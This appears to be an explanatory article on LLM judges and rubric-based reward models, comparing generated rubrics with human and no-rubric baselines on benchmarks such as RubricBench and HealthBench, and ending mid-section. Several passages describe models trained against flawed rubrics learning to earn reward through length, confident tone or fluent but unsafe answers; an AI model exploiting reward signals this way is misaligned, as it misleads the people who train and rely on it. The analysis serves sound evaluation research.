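# Rubric quality in LLM judges: how generated rubrics compare with baselines, and why safety and medicine are hard

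## What is a rubric, and what does an LLM judge do with it?

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, so that two markers look for the same things and students can see where they gained or lost points. In recent years, researchers have used rubrics to grade the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The grader is usually another language model, called an LLM judge or just a judge. Some papers call it a verifier or a grader.

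People use LLM judges because much of what they ask of a chatbot has no answer key. A program can compare a sum with the right number or run code against a set of tests, but it can't grade a research report or advice about chest pain this way. People can grade such answers, but slowly and at some expense. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential paper on the method, favored using a model instead because it can grade very many answers and explain each verdict in writing.

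*The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes the rubric as the standard and the judge as the evaluator. People often confuse the two, but either can be used without the other. An LLM judge can work from a bare instruction to pick the better answer, and a physician can apply a rubric by hand.

### Reward models

A reward model is a model whose scores or preferences developers use to train another model or to select among its answers. In training, the other model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those the reward model scored too highly.

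Reward models differ in what they write down on the way to a verdict. The oldest kind writes nothing. It takes a question and an answer and outputs one number. Developers usually fit it to pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

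Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 for answer A means that people should prefer it about 88% of the time. A generative reward model writes its reasoning before giving a rating. In *RubricBench*, a benchmark of 1,147 answer pairs with human-written rubrics, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that without explicit constraints, this reasoning is often a rationalisation, made up to fit the verdict the model was already likely to give. A rubric-aware reward model instead writes criteria based on the question, then checks the answers against them.

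### From one score to separate criteria

Until about 2023, most evaluation treated quality as indivisible. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. Models had taken on reasoning and instruction-following tasks, where a single number revealed little about why an answer had failed. At the same time, increasingly capable evaluators such as GPT-4 made more structured grading feasible. Training on automatically checkable rewards then worked well for mathematics and code, which made the lack of a similar method for open-ended tasks more obvious.

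One of researchers' two complaints about the single score was that it rewards length and polish. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the length bias to the training data, where longer answers are over-represented among those that annotators chose, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface features that have a similar effect, including bold text and exclamation marks.

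Not all reward models favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (both under 200 words on average), and then with a padded version of the correct answer, at about 477 words. A model unaffected by length would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases, and none of the five did. The oldest model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones favoured shorter answers, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer prefaced with an admission of doubt, which would be a problem when grading medical advice.

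The charge about polish is the better supported of the two, at least for judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted in Markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and the other in plain prose. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatted answers may be easier to read, but on 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred them 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred them 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, and all five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

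The other complaint about a bare score is that nobody can inspect it, and this holds whatever the judge's biases are. A reward of 0.7 doesn't show whether an answer earned it through accuracy or bullet points. With a rubric, a researcher can read the criteria, delete a bad one, change a weight, and see which item an answer failed. This is a real but limited gain. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, stress that a rubric organises the judge's work but doesn't remove its inconsistency or biases, and that the judge may construct its explanation for each verdict after the fact.

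### Kinds of rubric

A generic rubric applies the same list of criteria to every question. Soumik used one as a possible remedy for bias, with five headings (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) that would fit almost any question. An instance-specific rubric is written for one prompt. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a medical case. A generic criterion might require an answer to "include all relevant clinical facts", which helps only if the judge already knows what those facts are. The instance-specific version requires guidance on acetaminophen dosage for a user who weighs 50 kg, so the judge only has to look for expertise that the criterion's writer has already supplied. However, every question needs a new rubric, so researchers now have models write them.

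Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic rubrics, which give one overall mark, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes/no check. Most of the work on generated rubrics uses yes/no criteria, partly because graded scales are hard to apply consistently. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no criterion for factual accuracy. On four criteria with graded scales, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was usually within one step. They caution against treating this as a general ranking of criterion types, since the test had only one yes/no criterion. Zhang and colleagues concede that yes/no checks may fit poorly where quality is continuous, as in creative writing.

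A judge can receive the whole rubric and return one overall mark, which takes less compute but hides what each criterion contributed. Or it can assess each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one doesn't affect the verdict on the next. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating rubrics, also withholds the question. Its judge receives only the answer and one criterion, and assesses each criterion three times to even out variation in its verdicts. A criterion such as "gives the right dose" is useless in this setup, because the judge has no way to know the drug, the patient or the correct dose.

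A judge may grade one answer on its own or choose between two. A rubric works for both, since the judge can score each answer and pick the one with the higher score. A grade for a single answer has to be meaningful by itself, but a choice between two only requires the scores to be in the right order. Because a tiny difference can decide that choice, Tkachenko and colleagues ignore pairs whose scores differ by 0.10 or less when they test rubric scores against human preferences.

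### The score

Each criterion has a weight. A positive weight rewards something that the answer should contain, and a negative weight penalises a fault. The usual score adds up the weights of all the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, v_k(y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k(y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ meets the criterion and 0 if not. An answer "meets" a criterion with a negative weight when it has the fault the criterion describes.

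Take an invented example. A user writes that one calf has become painful and swollen since a long flight, and asks what to do. These are warning signs of a blood clot, and a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises medical assessment the same day | 7 |
| Names chest pain or breathlessness as a reason to call an ambulance | 5 |
| Asks about risk factors such as recent surgery | 3 |
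| Recommends massaging the calf | −6 |

The positive weights sum to 15. Answer A advises same-day assessment and asks about surgery, but suggests a massage in the meantime, so it scores (7 + 3 − 6)/15 = 4/15, or about 0.27. Answer B advises same-day assessment and gives the ambulance warning, but doesn't mention risk factors, so it scores (7 + 5)/15 = 12/15, or 0.80.

The denominator leaves out the negative weights so that the score can't exceed 1. *The Rules of the Game* gives a simpler formula that divides by the sum of all the weights, which works when they are all positive. On this rubric that sum is 9, so answer B would score 12/9. The standard formula can still give a score below 0. An answer that recommended a massage and met no other criterion would score −6/15. Rao and Callison-Burch clip such scores to 0. Others, including Skalnes and colleagues, drop the weights and report the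 fraction of criteria that the answer passes.

A rubric generator writes the criteria and a judge applies them, and either can fail while the other works perfectly. If the generator omits the penalty for massage, the judge correctly applies a defective rubric and answer A gets 10/15. Answer A gets the same score if the rubric includes the penalty but the judge overlooks the sentence about massage. Because both failures can produce the same score, an experimenter has to hold one part fixed and vary the other to tell them apart, for instance by giving the same judge first a generated rubric and then an expert rubric, one written by qualified people. Omissions can also reverse a ranking. If the generator omits both the massage penalty and the ambulance warning, answer A rises to 10/10 and answer B drops to 7/10.

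### HealthBench

Many of the comparisons between generated and expert rubrics use HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional, each ending with a user's message that the model under test must answer. Of these conversations, 85% are in English, and most are synthetic (Liu and Liu, 2025, *Dissecting HealthBench*). The rubrics are instance-specific, and 262 physicians wrote them. These physicians represent 60 countries and 26 specialties, and they wrote 48,562 distinct criteria (*Medmarks*, 2026). The median conversation has 11 criteria (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score follows the formula above, clipped to the range from 0 to 1 (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). Each criterion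 is also labelled by the kind of behaviour it tests: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. The conversations fall into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. Two notable subsets are HealthBench Consensus, 3,671 conversations with criteria that several physicians validated, and HealthBench Hard, 1,000 conversations on which models did badly.

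The scoring scheme lets an answer's merits offset its faults. Answer A in the calf example gave dangerous advice and still scored 4/15. *ClinConsensus*, which introduces a Chinese clinical benchmark, calls HealthBench's approach compensatory and adopts a stricter one, in which an answer gets no credit until it meets 10 of a case's 30 criteria. This threshold lowers the scores of answers that meet few criteria, but it doesn't single out one dangerous sentence in an otherwise thorough answer. A rubric can do that only if someone has written a penalty for it.

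### Yardsticks for a generated rubric

Researchers measure the quality of a generated rubric in several ways, which don't always give the same result. Preference accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the judge picks the answer that people preferred. The rubric gap is the difference in preference accuracy between a judge using an expert rubric and the same judge using its own rubric.

Other measures compare the generated rubric directly with the expert one. Rubric recall is the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers. The unmatched-item rate is the share of generated criteria that match no expert criterion. Zhang and colleagues call this the hallucination rate, but that name is harsh because a criterion the experts left out may still be sensible.

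Score correlation measures how closely the scores or rankings from a generated rubric follow those from an expert rubric on the same answers, regardless of how the rubrics are worded. Skalnes and colleagues introduced interventional transfer, in which a model edits an answer so that it passes or fails one rubric, and the experimenter measures how much the other rubric's verdicts change. A more practical test is to train a model on the generated rubric and see whether its answers improve. Execution errors, which are wrong verdicts caused by the judge misapplying a correct rubric, limit what even a perfect list of criteria can achieve.

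## How do models write rubrics?

The simplest method is to show a language model the user's question and ask for a rubric. More elaborate methods try to fix particular faults in that rubric, usually using other models' answers or records of which answers people preferred. The quality of this information limits how well the fixes work, so each method's assumptions about it matter.

### Writing from the prompt alone

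A prompt-only generator receives the question and instructions on how to word a criterion. The Rubricon system, by Tkachenko and colleagues, also starts by asking a model for a draft, and it gives the model a long style guide. Each criterion must test one thing, make clear what counts as a pass, and contain every fact the judge will need. For example, a criterion about the male lead of the 2021 film *Dune* has to name Timothée Chalamet. The model also labels each criterion critical, major or minor, which gives it a weight of 5, 3 or 1.

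A style guide improves the wording of the criteria but gives the generator no information about what the answers will contain. Prompt-only writing works only if the generator can tell what matters from the question alone. In the swollen calf example, it would have to foresee that some answers will recommend massage, which the user never mentioned. If it can't, it is likely to write criteria that almost any answer meets.

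A rubric written from the prompt alone can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that such rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, from 55.6% to 42.9%. They attribute the drop to gaps in coverage and to criteria that overlap or favour the worse answer. The other methods all use actual answers at some stage, so that the criteria reflect real differences between them.

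### Comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. It prompts a model to work in three steps. The model first copies out the question's explicit demands, such as a word limit, as "hard rules". It then lists concrete reasons why the preferred answer is better than the rejected one, and finally restates each reason as a general "principle". One example is a request for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The hard rules include the length limit, and the principles include original expression and a consistent tone.

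Comparing a good answer with a bad one should make the rubric less vague, since the generator can see what separated them. However, the last step removes some of that benefit. Its instructions forbid any principle that mentions a concrete fact, name or topic, so that the rubric doesn't merely describe one pair of answers. A principle that specified the right acetaminophen dose for a 50 kg user would break this rule. The generator would have to ask for something like "accurate, specific guidance" instead, and the judge would again need to know the dose.

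Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics. A model judges the same pair using the new rubric, and they discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the label. Where the data contain a ranked list of answers, the model must judge at least half of the possible pairs correctly with the rubric, and they keep only the correctly judged pairs. This removes many rubrics that favor the worse answer overall, but it's a weak test of any single criterion. On one pair, a judge with a useless rubric would match the label about half the time by chance, and a rubric with seven sound criteria and one harmful one could easily pass.

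The surviving rubrics serve as training examples for a smaller generator, built on the open model Qwen3-8B, which learns to write rubrics from the question alone, without seeing the answers to be graded. This is convenient because one stored rubric can be used to grade any number of answers to that question, but it is again a prompt-only generator, though a better-trained one.

The training also assumes that the preference labels are right, and in OpenRubrics many of the labels don't come from people. For some instruction-following questions, the preferred answer is one that passed automatic checks. For the science and medical questions, Liu and colleagues had several small open models write answers, then used two reward models to pick the best and worst. A medical rubric therefore describes what the reward models scored highly, which may include length or a confident tone. Liu and colleagues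 acknowledge that their filter can leave such biases in place.

### Splitting broad criteria

A correct criterion doesn't help a judge choose between answers if every answer meets it. Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), Shen and colleagues' method, addresses this by splitting broad criteria into narrower ones. RRD gives the generator the question and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the generator proposes a first list of criteria. A model then checks which answers meet each criterion. If more than two do, RRD prompts the generator to split that criterion. For example, "Gives safety advice" might become one criterion about when to call an ambulance and another about not massaging the calf.

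New criteria must pass two filters. One rejects a criterion if it favours the answers of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues call such criteria misaligned. The other rejects a criterion that largely repeats an existing one. The splitting continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.

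Splitting can go too far, because any two answers differ in some way, and a generator that keeps looking for differences will eventually pick up incidental differences in style among the eight samples. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on the redundancy filter and the stopping rule to limit it.

The sample answers also have to be good. If several strong answers all meet a criterion, it is too coarse to separate them, and weak answers can't show this. RRD worked less well on JudgeBench when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Gemini as a source of samples.

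The remaining problem is double counting. If a rubric asks whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor today and also whether it conveys urgency, most answers will pass both or fail both, and one virtue earns credit twice. Shen and colleagues show why this limits the value of a longer rubric. Suppose that there are $m$ equally weighted criteria, that each leans towards the better answer by an average amount $\mu$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the noise in any two of them has correlation $\rho$. Then

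$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction is the effective number of independent criteria. Ten criteria count as ten if they are uncorrelated, but as only 1.8 if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more criteria can't raise the total above 2. The bound also requires $\mu$ to be positive, which is why RRD tries to remove criteria that favour worse answers.

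RRD's preferred weighting reduces the influence of overlapping criteria:

$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, which records how they vary together, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If three criteria each have a variance of 1, and two of them are correlated at 0.8 while the third is unrelated to either, the overlapping two get weights of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1. The overlapping pair then counts for about 1.5 in total instead of 2, so the weights only partly correct for the overlap.

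This calculation needs no preference labels, but it ignores how important each criterion is. The best weights would depend on how informative each criterion is, which can't be estimated without labels. Shen and colleagues defend the scheme for open-ended tasks in which no single criterion dominates. It would work poorly for the calf question, where same-day assessment matters much more than asking about recent surgery. When one criterion dominates, they suggest letting a language model assign the weights.

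### Drafting, adding and pruning

Rubricon turns RRD's comparison of strong and weak models into a number. For each question, Tkachenko and colleagues first collect five answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. The judge then checks each answer against each criterion three times. The strong–weak edge of a criterion $c$ is the difference between the two models' pass rates:

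$$e(c) = \frac{1}{|Y_s|}\sum_{y \in Y_s}\bar{v}(c,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Y_w|}\sum_{y \in Y_w}\bar{v}(c,y)$$

$Y_s$ and $Y_w$ are the sets of strong and weak answers, and $\bar{v}(c,y)$ is the share of the judge's checks in which answer $y$ passes. With five strong answers there are 15 verdicts per criterion, and with three weak ones there are 9. For the calf question, invented results might look like this:

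| Criterion | Strong model passes | Weak model passes | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names chest pain or breathlessness as a reason to call an ambulance | 14/15 = 0.93 | 1/9 = 0.11 | +0.82 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 15/15 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0 |
| Says that a clot can't be confirmed without a scan | 6/15 = 0.40 | 6/9 = 0.67 | −0.27 |

The strong model scores higher than the weak model on the ambulance criterion, and the two score the same on the criterion about advice to see a doctor. The weak model scores higher on the criterion about a scan, so Rubricon would delete that criterion, although a clinician might well want to keep it.

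Rubricon's generator first writes five independent drafts of the rubric, each based on the question, the strong model's answers and any expert material that comes with the task. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge (the average for the three criteria above is just under 0.2). In tests by Tkachenko and colleagues, this choice contributed little to the final result, and most of the improvement came from later steps, which add missing criteria and remove misleading ones.

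Rubricon adds criteria in four steps. It first looks through the four rejected drafts for anything the chosen one lacks. It then breaks the question into its separate demands and checks that a criterion enforces each one. In the third step, negative probing, a model writes the worst plausible answer that still satisfies the whole rubric. A reviewing model, which doesn't see the rubric, lists that answer's defects, and another call turns them into criteria. The fourth step works similarly but starts with an attempt at an excellent answer, so that the reviewer can point out what a model would leave out even when following the rubric.

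In one example, a user in rural Nigeria asks whether the anaesthetic lidocaine is available locally. Negative probing produced a criterion that untrained people shouldn't buy and inject it themselves, even if a pharmacy will sell it.

The instructions for the two probing steps allow a criterion to require a specific number or citation only if that content appears in the question, follows from it, or is common knowledge. Without this rule, a judge that only checks whether a figure is present could reward an invented one.

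Rubricon then deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, and any that a model flags as "shallow", meaning that an evasive or weak answer could pass it. The flagging instructions single out prohibitions, which an answer can meet by saying nothing, and criteria that reward hedging or announcing a method without carrying it out. The system can repeat this cycle of adding and deleting criteria, and the main experiments run it twice.

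The style guide encourages the generator to write criteria that begin "Does not", but the pruning step then treats these criteria as suspect. Its instructions exempt necessary safety criteria, though the exemption doesn't always work. In another example, a user's friend has eaten peanuts, has a swelling throat and is struggling to breathe. Pruning removed seven of the rubric's 23 criteria, six of them as shallow. These included a criterion against reassuring the user that the friend could safely stay at home and one against advice that could increase the danger.

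Tkachenko and colleagues point out that the sample answers all met three of the removed criteria, and they think future answers are unlikely to fail them. This is a fair argument for ranking strong models, but it is weaker when the rubric supplies the reward in training, because the model may start making mistakes that none of the samples contained, and the rubric would no longer penalise them. By contrast, the physicians' rubric for the same question lists eight faults to penalise.

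### When the stronger model is the wrong guide

RRD's misalignment filter and Rubricon's edge both assume that the stronger model's answer is better. Tkachenko and colleagues concede that this isn't guaranteed, but consider exceptions unlikely if the two models differ enough in ability. This is plausible for whole answers, since GPT-5.1 will usually write a better answer than Llama 3.1 8B.

But the filters test one criterion at a time, and an answer can be better overall yet worse on the point that a criterion checks. A stronger model is typically more fluent, more detailed and better at giving users what they ask for, but none of this makes it more cautious. Suppose a user with chest pain asks for a home treatment to avoid going to hospital. The weak model only tells the user to seek emergency care, while the strong model gives the same warning and then adds a well-organised treatment plan.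 A criterion requiring the answer to decline to offer home treatment would have a negative edge, so both methods would discard it. They would keep a criterion requiring clear steps, because its edge would be positive. The finished rubric would then favour the more dangerous answer, and the calculation would not show that anything was wrong.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, warning that the filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. They advise switching it off or replacing it in such domains. One replacement they suggest is comparing answers from several strong models, which would correct a quirk of one model but not a fault that the strong models share. Their other suggestion is to exempt the kinds of criteria where the comparison is known to go wrong. This seems safer, although someone has to identify those kinds first.

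Part of their case for the filter is that strong models' verdicts agree well with people's preferences. This is evidence that strong models judge well, but it doesn't show that the answers they write are better on every point.

It is unclear how often the assumption fails in practice. In the peanut example, Rubricon also deleted a criterion that penalised stating the diagnosis with certainty. This brought its ranking closer to that of the physicians, who scored an answer that called the reaction anaphylaxis outright above one that said it could be. In the lidocaine example, it deleted a criterion that asked for a disclaimer, and again matched the physicians' scores better. So a negative edge sometimes does identify unnecessary caution. But Tkachenko and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate the method, and it is good to be blunt in an emergency. When the facts are in doubt, the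 same rule could delete a criterion that rewards admitting uncertainty. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already penalise such admissions.

### Training a generator by reinforcement learning

The remaining approach trains the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the results its rubrics produce. Tkachenko and colleagues describe one such generator, QSRG, whose reward combines agreement with human preferences, a valid format and another model's assessment of the rubric.

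In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the judge as well as the rubric generator. They argue that if the two are trained separately, the generator may write criteria that the judge can't apply. Their system, Rubric-ARM, uses a copy of Qwen3-8B for each role. Both copies first learn to imitate existing rubrics and judgements, then train with reinforcement learning on question-and-answer pairs from the general-domain part of OpenRubrics.

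Training alternates between the rubric generator and the judge. While the judge trains, the generator stays fixed and writes one rubric for each question. The judge uses that rubric to choose between two answers. It receives a reward if its choice matches the preference label, and a further reward for addressing every criterion in the required format. The judge then stays fixed while the generator trains. The generator writes a rubric from the question alone, the judge applies it to the two answers, and the generator's reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

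The judge trains first because an unreliable judge makes the generator's reward unreliable. A good rubric can earn 0 because the judge misapplied it, and a bad one can earn 1 by luck. Training the generator also involves a source of noise that training the judge doesn't, because each new rubric changes the judge's chance of being right. Xu and colleagues prove that early updates to the generator are noisier than updates to a judge working from fixed rubrics. Their proof relies on an assumption about the relative size of the two models' gradients, which are the adjustments that training computes.

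Rubric-ARM doesn't need guidance from a stronger model, but it relies heavily on the preference labels. The generator never sees the two answers, so it can't just describe the winner. It can still learn to write criteria that tend to earn rewards across the dataset. If annotators usually chose the longer answer, a criterion asking for thorough detail would often earn a reward, whether or not the detail was useful.

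The generator also receives a single reward for the whole rubric, so one harmful criterion among nine sound ones isn't penalized as long as the verdict is right. RRD and Rubricon can find and delete a single bad criterion, but only by relying on the stronger model. Rubric-ARM relies on the annotators instead. If they preferred a well-written answer because they didn't notice a clinical error in it, the generator is rewarded for a rubric that also misses the error.

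## Do generated rubrics give better verdicts than no rubric or a human rubric?

The most direct test of a rubric keeps the judge and the answer pairs the same and changes only the rubric. Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to run this comparison. They found that a judge's verdicts improve a little when it uses its own rubric and a great deal when it uses a human one. Another group has since reproduced the large gain from human rubrics. The small gain from a judge's own rubric is less reliable, and on more ordinary data such a rubric often makes the verdicts worse.

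### The RubricBench comparison

The 1,147 pairs come from three existing collections, HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, which already record the better answer in each pair. Zhang and colleagues thought most of these pairs were too easy, so they kept only those that were difficult in at least one of three ways. Some questions make several demands, including unstated ones (an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon). In some pairs, the worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. In others, an answer may reach a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning. General chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs they kept, coding and STEM about 24% each, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7%.

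Two annotators then wrote a rubric for each question without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping only criteria that both supported. Most rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria. For a request to plan a walking tour for elderly people, a rubric might require rest breaks even though the request doesn't mention them. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, so "expert" means less here than in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria.

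The measure is preference accuracy, where random guessing scores 50%. Each judge gave verdicts with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the question alone, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Gain from own rubric | Human rubric | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 19.0 | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 6.5 | 73.4% | 26.7 |
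| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 4.4 | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 3.1 | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 3.1 | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 2.4 | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 1.6 | 85.3% | 27.3 |

Every judge was more accurate with its own rubric than with none, but for five of the seven the gain was under 5 points. Switching from its own rubric to the human one added at least 22 points for every judge, and this gap was not much smaller for stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate judge using its own rubric, at only 60%. Even with human rubrics, no judge got much above 85%, partly because judges misapply good criteria.

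The comparison between the two rubrics is better controlled than the comparison with no rubric. A judge with a rubric must rule on each criterion for both answers and justify each ruling, while a judge without one gets only a general instruction to pick the better answer. Some of the small gain from a judge's own rubric may therefore come from working through the answers more carefully, whatever the criteria are.

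Zhang and colleagues also had two annotators judge 100 of the pairs, and their accuracy was 92% with the human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy on the same pairs fell from 83% to 54%. With 100 pairs, the margin of error around 61% is about 10 points either way, too small to explain a 31-point drop. A weak judge can't be the main cause of the gap, since people who judged well with the human rubrics did badly with the generated ones. However, the annotators never judged without a rubric, so the study can't show whether the generated rubrics misled them or just failed to help.

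Using more computation to generate rubrics didn't help either. Increasing the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Asking the models to refine their rubrics changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Adding more human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, which was already higher than its score with a full generated rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight.

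### What the gap measures

These results show that human rubrics work much better on these pairs. It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary pairs, because the filtering affects the baselines.

DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% without a rubric, and 26.5% on general chat, while random guessing would score about 50%. To score this far below chance, a judge has to be responding to something that reliably favors the worse answer. The benchmark's filter selected for this by keeping pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more polished. Reversing all of DeepSeek's verdicts would have given about 61%, assuming that every one was a valid pick, which is higher than its score with its own rubric. Its 19-point gain from writing a rubric therefore comes mostly from avoiding a bias that the benchmark was designed to penalize.

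The no-rubric baseline also varies between studies. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several judges on the same 1,147 pairs. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1%, 16 points higher than Zhang and colleagues found with nearly the same printed instructions. With its own rubric, it scored only 51.8%. Across five judges, the average was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with the judge's own. A newer model, GPT-5.4, also did slightly worse with its own rubric (60.3%) than without one (61.1%).

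One possible source of the discrepancy is the amount of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe their no-rubric condition as a verdict without intermediate reasoning, but the prompt they print asks for reasoning first. Whatever the cause, a difference of three or four points between no rubric and a judge's own rubric deserves little weight. The benefit of the human rubric is better supported. Sun and colleagues found that it raised GPT-OSS-120B from 59.0% to 83.1%, a gain of 24 points, compared with 28 in the original test.

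The benchmark's human rubrics and its preference labels both come from people. The annotators couldn't tailor a rubric to the winning answer, since they hadn't seen it, but they may share habits with whoever labelled the pairs, such as a dislike of unrequested extras. A generated rubric that applied a different but defensible standard would lose points for it. This is fine if the aim is to predict what people prefer. But the 85% is how often a model using one group's rubrics agreed with another group's preferences, and shouldn't be read as the share of cases in which the human rubric was right.

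The gap between human and generated rubrics is almost certainly smaller on ordinary pairs. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, three general benchmarks that have no human rubrics. It averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it generated itself. A perfect rubric could raise the 78.5% by at most 21.5 points, and one that left the judge with the same error rate as on RubricBench would add far less.

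### When a generated rubric is worse than none

In the same figures, the judge scores 8.5 points lower when it writes a rubric first. Sun and colleagues suggest that on these benchmarks the model's overall impression is already a good guide, and that the criteria it writes replace this impression with something cruder. Their instructions tell the judge to use only the rubric, so if the rubric omits the point that matters, the judge isn't supposed to consider it.

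This would explain why a judge's own rubric can look useful on RubricBench and harmful elsewhere. When first impressions are misleading, judging by almost anything else is an improvement. It also fits GPT-OSS-120B's only clear gain, which was on following precise instructions, from 67.5% to 70.2%. If a user asks for exactly four bullet points, a generator can copy that requirement into the rubric so that the judge counts them.

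Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, found a similar pattern with other models. They tested five general-purpose models as judges, each with and without its own rubric, on RewardBench and on RewardBench 2, where the judge must pick the best of four answers and guessing gives 25%. The rubric lowered accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons. Qwen3-8B fell from 82.4% to 78.0% on RewardBench and from 57.0% to 50.6% on RewardBench 2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed little, gaining 0.4 points on one benchmark and losing 1.7 on the other.

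Even a judge trained to use rubrics did better without them. Rubric-ARM trains a rubric generator and a judge in alternation, and its judge scored 85.5% on RewardBench without rubrics and 79.4% with rubrics from that generator. In one case, a better rubric writer removed the harm but gave no clear gain. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics for Qwen3-8B, accuracy returned to about the level without a rubric.

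Most of Qwen3-8B's loss on RewardBench 2 comes from safety questions, on which it fell from 69.6% to 41.1%. Without that category, its average drops by less than a point, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores about 2 points higher with its own rubric. Sun and colleagues also found that generated rubrics often make verdicts worse, but the losses were in different categories. In their tests, GPT-OSS-120B lost little on safety and a lot on chat and on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers.

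Yue and colleagues had a model classify a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures. The most common categories were missing criteria (34%) and criteria that were misdirected or too rigid (24%). They attribute both problems to the generator not having seen the answers. That can't be the full explanation, because the RubricBench annotators didn't see the answers either, and their rubrics worked well. People seem able to compensate by anticipating what could go wrong, which current generators mostly can't do.

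### Letting the generator see sample answers

Shen and colleagues report the sharpest losses in their paper on Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which repeatedly splits criteria that too many sample answers meet. They tested RRD on 350 JudgeBench pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on 10,200 human preferences from PPE. The same model wrote the rubric and judged the pair.

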